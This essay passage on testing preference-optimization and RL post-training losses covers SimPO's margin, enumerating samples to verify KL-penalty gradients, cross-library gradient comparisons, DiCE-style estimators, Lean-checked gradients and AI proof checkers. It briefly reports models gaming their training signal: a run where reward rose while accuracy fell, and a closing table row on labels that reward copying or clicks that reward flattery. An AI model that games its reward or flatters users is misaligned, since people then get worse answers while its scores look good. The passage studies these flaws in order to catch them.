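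3. Repeat the calculation with one hard label per pair, then with a response that appears in no pair, then with a model that has too few parameters to fit the preferences. This takes a few more hours. It identifies the policies at the minimum, but not which of them training will reach.

4. List every sample the algorithm could draw on a tiny answer space, weight each step by its probability, and compare the total with a finite-difference gradient of the exact objective. With three responses and groups of four there are only 81 ordered groups. The test covers the expected update, so it says nothing about noise, or about how a large network spreads an update across responses.

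5. Predict where a small run will end, write the prediction down, and then train it. A toy policy takes minutes and a small language model takes hours. The run is uninformative if the correct and faulty versions would end in nearly the same place.

6. In real runs, log quantities that the loss does not contain, such as the measured KL and the probability of preferred responses. Logging is cheap, but a warning comes only after the expensive run has started, and the developer needs to know what the values ought to be.

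### SimPO's target margin

SimPO, the variant of DPO with a length correction, a margin and no reference policy, is a good subject for the first three steps because its benchmark results are strong. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define a response's score as its average log-probability per token times $\beta$, and minimize

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\gamma\big),\qquad s(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

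They recommend a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and a margin $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

The paper supports two readings of the intended objective. It presents the formula as a Bradley-Terry model with a margin, which suggests that score gaps should match how often people prefer one response to another. It also says the margin is meant to make the winner's score exceed the loser's by at least $\gamma$, which is a ranking goal unrelated to those frequencies. The calculation below tests the first reading.

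Suppose people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $p$, and let $d$ be the score gap. The expected loss is $-p\log\sigma(d-\gamma)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d-\gamma)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $p\,\sigma(\gamma-d)=(1-p)\,\sigma(\gamma+d)$, a quadratic in $e^d$ with the solution

$$e^d=\frac{(2p-1)+\sqrt{(2p-1)^2+4p(1-p)e^{-2\gamma}}}{2(1-p)e^{-\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma=0$ this is $p/(1-p)$, the ordinary logistic fit.

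| People who prefer $a$ | Gap, plain logistic fit | Gap, SimPO with γ = 1 | Preference that SimPO's gap implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 1.65 | 84% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 99.6% |

SimPO gets the order right but overstates every preference except a tie. Changing $\beta$ can't fix this because the distortion is uneven. The margin multiplies the gap by $(1+e^\gamma)/2$ (1.86 here) for very weak preferences, but adds about $\gamma$ to it for very strong ones.

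The cause is that SimPO's formula does not define probabilities. When two scores are equal and $\gamma=1$, it gives each response a 27% chance of winning, so the two chances add up to only 54%. SimPO subtracts the margin $\gamma$ from whichever response won. Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a margin a home advantage, but a home advantage belongs to a team known before the match.

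Once there are three responses, the reward gaps SimPO learns depend on how often each pair is compared, even when the Bradley-Terry model is true. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, a plain fit gives gaps of 1.00 between neighboring responses whatever the counts. SimPO with $\gamma=1$ gives gaps of 1.54 when the counts are equal. If annotators compare the top two responses ten times as often as the other pairs, the gaps are 1.63 at the top and 1.51 at the bottom. The effect is small, and the responses stay in the correct order.

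With one hard label, the loss is minimized by an infinite gap, as in DPO. The margin only shifts the curve, so the loss reaches 0.01 at a gap of 5.6 instead of 4.6. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient for this case and shows that training keeps widening the gap after the preferred response is already more likely. It claims that this stops at a per-token log-probability gap of $\gamma/\beta$, but the gradient there is still half its maximum size and never reaches zero.

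SimPO, like DPO, does nothing to preserve the probability of a response that appears in no pair. In the earlier four-response example, with one-token responses, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the SimPO loss is 0.054 for the policy that gives the winner 70% and 0.0003 for the policy that gives it 1%. When the responses in a pair differ in length, the loss can also fall even though both log-probabilities drop by the same amount. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, lowering both log-probabilities by 10 raises the score gap by 0.1, which lowers the loss.

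The small model is the one-parameter policy that DPO made worse than its reference in Gopalan and colleagues' example. At $\beta=1$, the margin moves $\theta$ from 0.40 to 0.75 and lowers the average reward from 0.90 to 0.85. The margin doesn't change how uneven the pair counts must be before the ranking reverses.

A developer who wants score gaps to reflect how strongly annotators agree should therefore not use a margin, and more data would not help. The calculation does not show that SimPO trains worse models. Most preference datasets compare each pair once, so if scores can take any value, the loss is minimized only by an infinite gap, with or without a margin, and the result depends on when training stops. The length correction also affects the final policy far more than the margin does. For two 100-token responses at $\beta=2$, a score gap of 0.20 already makes the better one about 23,000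 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 0.37 makes it about 110 million times as likely, a difference nobody could detect by reading samples.

Meng and colleagues report two results that the population minimizer does not explain. Quality improves as the margin grows but declines when the margin becomes too large, and SimPO beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.

### Listing every sample

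Suppose two responses $a$ and $b$ have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference gives each 50%, and $\beta=1$. The algorithm draws groups of two, subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and adds k3 to the loss. When the policy gives $a$ with probability 0.8, these are all the possible steps on its log-odds:

| Group | Probability | Reward part | Penalty part | Step |
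|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both $a$ | 64% | 0 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| One of each | 32% | 0.250 | 0.638 | −0.388 |
| Both $b$ | 4% | 0 | 1.200 | −1.200 |
| Average | | 0.080 | 0.300 | −0.220 |

For the comparison, the developer computes the exact objective (expected reward minus KL) twice, once with the log-odds raised by 0.01 and once with them lowered by 0.01, and divides the difference by 0.02. The result is −0.062.

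The exact gradient and the expected update are both negative, so with only one parameter they point in the same direction, and changing the learning rate could make up for their difference in size. The developer therefore has to repeat the comparison at several values of $p$ and find where each quantity crosses zero. The exact gradient is zero at $p=0.731$, the intended optimum, but the expected update is zero at $p=0.618$.

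Replacing k3 with k2, which has the right gradient, moves the stopping point only to 0.622, so most of the error must come from something else. Subtracting the group's mean shrinks the reward part by a factor of $(K-1)/K$ but leaves the penalty alone, so the effective coefficient is $\beta K/(K-1)$. It is twice the nominal value for groups of 2, 14% too high for groups of 8 and 1.6% too high for groups of 64. With k2 and half the nominal $\beta$, groups of two stop at 0.731 as intended. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation happens to cancel this factor for groups of two with right-or-wrong rewards. For larger groups, it makes the balance between reward and penalty vary with the success rate.)

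A finite-difference test has to use the exact objective, summed over every response, so that changes in the sampling probabilities count. The usual gradient check changes a parameter slightly, recomputes the loss on the same batch and compares the change with the gradient from automatic differentiation. The faulty k3 penalty passes this check because both calculations treat the sampled responses as fixed.

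The test itself may also have a bug. One safeguard is to put k1 in the loss on purpose, which removes the penalty from the expected update, and confirm that the test fails.

### A run with a predicted end

The enumeration predicts that a toy policy trained with this algorithm will stop at 0.618. If it does, the developer has confirmed both the fault and its explanation. If it stops anywhere else, including 0.731, the analysis is incomplete. Gao and colleagues' predictions for GRPO with group rewards passed a similar test on a 9-billion-parameter model.

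The developer should choose settings at which the correct and faulty losses lead to very different policies. For example, a test to tell the reverse KL from the forward KL should use a small $\beta$, because the two lead to nearly the same policy at $\beta=1$. The developer must also use several random seeds. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with AI agents, warns that a numerical check can confirm a false claim on the one seed that someone happened to run.

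### What to log in a real run

SimPO has no reference policy in its loss, so a developer has to measure the KL separately to learn how far the model has moved. Meng and colleagues found that the KL was low in their runs and attribute this to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models. Another team's run may not share those conditions.

They also measured whether the trained model gives the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, a comparison that DPO's loss does not contain. It did so for only about half of the training pairs. This does not show that DPO failed, because the KL-regularized optimum can also leave the preferred response less likely than the rejected one.

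In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book organized around failed runs, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For that pattern, Verma recommends logging each component of the reward separately and auditing the model's behavior. Verma also describes an evaluation on 36 samples in which the ranking changed when the sample grew to 500, so measurements outside the loss need enough data too.

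### What library tests compare

Developers of training software often test gradients by comparing their program with another. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes such a test for a new GPT-2 trainer. Before training, its developers gave it the same weights and batch as llm.c, an existing trainer, and compared the two programs' activations, loss, all 148 parameter gradients and ten optimizer steps. They compared all four because the loss can match when the gradients are wrong, and the loss and gradients can both match when the optimizer is wrong.

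*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that such comparisons catch problems that loss curves miss. Plumbline is Amazon's system for checking training software before a long run. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. Comparisons with a trusted reference were the first to catch 29 of the silent problems, while whole training runs were the first to catch only one. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed their stability checks.

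In one case, the loading code had transposed a weight matrix in each of the 32 experts (parallel subnetworks) of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The matrices are square, so no shape check failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but still fell during training. In another case, some weights of a DeepSeek model received eight times their correct gradient when the software split the model across eight processors.

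Plumbline's gradient test takes one step with the framework and one with the model's official code, then measures the relative difference for each part of the network. A part fails if the difference exceeds four times the measured noise. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, the difference was at most 3.44 times the noise for the unmodified recipe with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times the noise for failing steps with a known defect. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, Plumbline also inserts that fault and requires the check to detect it.

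Wen and colleagues also describe the tests in two of NVIDIA's libraries. Megatron-LM's tests compare short and resumed runs with reference runs, and Megatron-Bridge requires comparing the model with its Hugging Face version on one prompt. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) counted the tests in two other libraries. In Transformers, 45% of the tests cover single components and 34% cover whole models, while in vLLM, which serves models, the shares are 54% and 5%. These shares don't measure how many tests check a gradient.

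Comparing two programs cannot expose an error in a formula that both implement. Two libraries that had copied GRPO's KL penalty from *DeepSeekMath* would compute identical values. Plumbline's check of the loss treats average cross-entropy as the correct answer, which suits supervised fine-tuning but not preference losses or reinforcement learning. The enumeration test instead needs the objective itself as its reference.

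### Tools that supply the missing gradient term

Software can also add the score-function term automatically, using a method that predates RLHF for language models. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) represent a calculation as a graph in which some nodes are ordinary functions and others draw random samples. They prove that differentiating a surrogate loss gives an unbiased gradient. This loss is the sum of the original costs plus, for each random draw, its log-probability times the costs that depend on it. Those costs are treated as constants in the added terms.

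For k1, the surrogate is $k_1+[k_1]\log\pi(y)$, where the bracketed value is held fixed. In the earlier two-outcome example, its gradient is 0.294 for the first outcome and −0.067 for the second. The average is 0.222, which is the correct gradient of the reverse KL. The average gradient of k1 alone was zero.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, get the same effect by multiplying each cost by

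$$\exp\big(\tau-\text{stop}(\tau)\big),\qquad \tau=\log\pi(y),$$

where "stop" tells the software to treat its argument as a constant. The factor always equals 1, so the cost doesn't change, but its derivative is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which supplies the missing term. On fresh samples GRPO's importance weight has the same value and derivative, which is why multiplying k3 by it repaired the gradient in *DeepSeek-V3.2*.

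DiCE also gives correct second and higher derivatives, which the surrogate loss does not. In a toy problem with a true second derivative of −4, the surrogate gives −2. The difference matters for methods that differentiate through a learning step, but not for PPO or GRPO, which use only first derivatives. Pyro and TensorFlow Probability, two libraries for probabilistic models, include DiCE-style estimators. The original DiCE could not use a learned critic to reduce noise, and *Loaded DiCE* (2019) removed that restriction. *Storchastic* (van Krieken, Tomczak and ten Teije, 2021) introduced a PyTorch library that lets the developer choose a gradient estimator for each sampling step and keeps the estimates unbiased for derivatives of any order.

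These tools would also have prevented GRPO's error with rewards that depend on the group. They multiply a group's average reward by the sum of $\nabla\log\pi$ over all members, which gives the correct $-0.192\lambda$ in the earlier example with two equally good answers. Schulman and colleagues had also proved a general condition for safe baselines, and the mean reward of the other responses does not meet it in this case.

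The tools work only if they can identify which values the policy sampled. Language-model programs commonly generate text in separate software and load it as data, which breaks the link between the parameters and the samples. The standard code in Lambert's book explicitly restores this link for the reward, but not for a KL estimate that a programmer adds to the loss.

### Machine-checked gradients

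A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) used one called Lean to build Certigrad, a small training system with a machine-checked proof that its sampled gradients are unbiased. The theorem is about the average over samples, so it covers the fault that an ordinary gradient check misses.

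Attempting the proof exposes mistakes. In the Certigrad paper's introductory example, a programmer codes the derivative of $\log(1+e^x)$ as $1/(1+e^x)$. Lean reduces the claim that this code is correct to $1/(1+e^x)=e^x/(1+e^x)$, which nobody can prove because it is false. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer needed. Work on Certigrad's proof exposed two errors in a short piece of code for reusing stored results, along with several missing conditions in the theorem.

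On a small image model, Certigrad took 7% longer per epoch than TensorFlow. The proof applies to exact real numbers, while the program runs on floating-point numbers and relies on an unverified library for matrix operations. Selsam and colleagues also assumed basic mathematical facts instead of proving them, and one false assumption can invalidate the whole proof. For example, assuming $x/x=1$ without the condition $x\ne0$ is enough to prove that $0=1$.

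*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) covers much more of modern machine learning, including attention and reinforcement-learning objectives, in a programming style close to PyTorch's. It proves that backpropagation returns the correct derivative for any supported graph of operations, but lists GPU code as unverified. The theorem covers only the differentiation of a given function. If a developer wrote k3 as a loss on fixed samples, TorchLean would differentiate it correctly, and the update would still follow the forward KL.

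### AI systems that check derivations

AI systems can now look for errors in a paper's mathematics before anyone builds on it. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them mathematical. Human experts reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. The researchers also inserted 90 errors into copies of their own papers to estimate how many the checker missed. The checker found 60% of them, and 67% of the mathematical ones.

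Errors that invalidate a paper's main claims were harder to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI models to insert 713 such errors into accepted conference papers. GPT-5, the best of five models, located 19% when allowed three guesses and 39% when allowed ten. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested checkers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected them, and the checkers missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight attempts. Bianchi's and Xi's figures are for 2025 models, and newer models probably do better.

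Authors already find such tools useful. According to NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, authors used Google's Paper Assistant Tool before submitting to ICML, another conference. Of the respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps that took them more than an hour to fix. But these tools can miss errors, so a clean report is weak evidence that there are none.

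Formal proofs provide much stronger evidence, and AI agents have made them easier to write. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of the main theorems of seven research papers, and the work uncovered a gap in a published proof. *Paper2Lean* (2026) applied a similar system to 20 papers on mathematical optimization. In *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026), humans planned and agents completed proofs covering a large part of statistical learning theory, exposing assumptions that textbooks leave unstated. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proposes that theoretical results on small, self-contained models should increasingly come with a Lean proof, and supplies two for its own theorems. The calculations in steps 2 and 3 also concern small, self-contained models.

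*KAPPA* (2026) combines agents with Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers. On four test papers, 17 of its 19 verdicts agreed with an answer key. On three published papers, it found each known error at the step identified in the authors' correction. The same model working as a single agent with Lean also found these errors, but it missed problems in the longest paper and sometimes added assumptions it needed without stating them. The evaluation covered 42 results, too few to estimate an error rate. Formal proof also uses a lot of computation. In *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics, an agent based on GPT-5.4 used about 2 million tokens per problem.

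A proof assistant checks only the statement it receives, which is its main weakness for testing a loss. *VALG* (2026) points out that formal provers generally take their target as fixed and don't check whether it answers the original question. Lean would accept DPO's derivation, which is correct, but DPO can still miss the intended optimum with finite data or a limited policy. It would be more useful to prove that the loss's minimizer is the intended optimum, because the developer would have to list the conditions under which that holds. Formalizing Yang and colleagues' theorem about DPO and RLHF would probably have failed where their proof switches from preference probabilities to recorded winners.

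### The cheapest check for each flaw

The table gives the number of the cheapest step that would have exposed each flaw, with the case to try.

| Flaw | Step | Case to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model puts a rarely compared response infinitely far ahead or behind | 3 | One hard label |
| Reward model ranks by average win rate, so the order depends on pair counts | 2 | Three responses, annotators who disagree |
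| IPO's optimum depends on which responses developers sample | 2 | Three responses, unequal sampling |
| SimPO's margin overstates preferences | 2 | Two responses, 55% agreement |
| DPO leaves a limited policy worse than its reference | 3 | One parameter, three responses |
| β does not limit how far DPO moves the policy | 3 | One hard label |
| DPO and IPO let probability move to unseen responses | 3 | Four responses, one pair |
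| Preferred responses lose probability through shared parameters | 5 | A bag-of-words model; in a real run, log their probability |
| An exact KL penalty permits rare responses with huge reward errors | 2 | The objective's own optimum, with one response at probability $10^{-9}$ |
| The KL-regularized optimum nearly eliminates slightly worse responses | 2 | The objective's own optimum, with a small β |
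| k1 or k3 in the loss gives the wrong KL gradient | 4 | Two outcomes |
| A token-level KL loss ignores effects on later tokens | 4 | Responses of two tokens |
| The KL penalty is wrong on samples from an older policy | 4 | Two outcomes, a separate sampling policy |
| Subtracting the group's mean raises the effective β | 4 | Groups of two, with a KL penalty |
| Dividing by the standard deviation reweights prompts | 4 | Two prompts with different success rates |
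| Dividing by length makes long wrong answers likelier | 4 | Three responses of different lengths |
| Subtracting the group's mean cancels a diversity bonus | 4 | Groups of two |
| Labels reward copying, or user clicks reward flattery | None | People have to read the outputs with the intended goal in mind |
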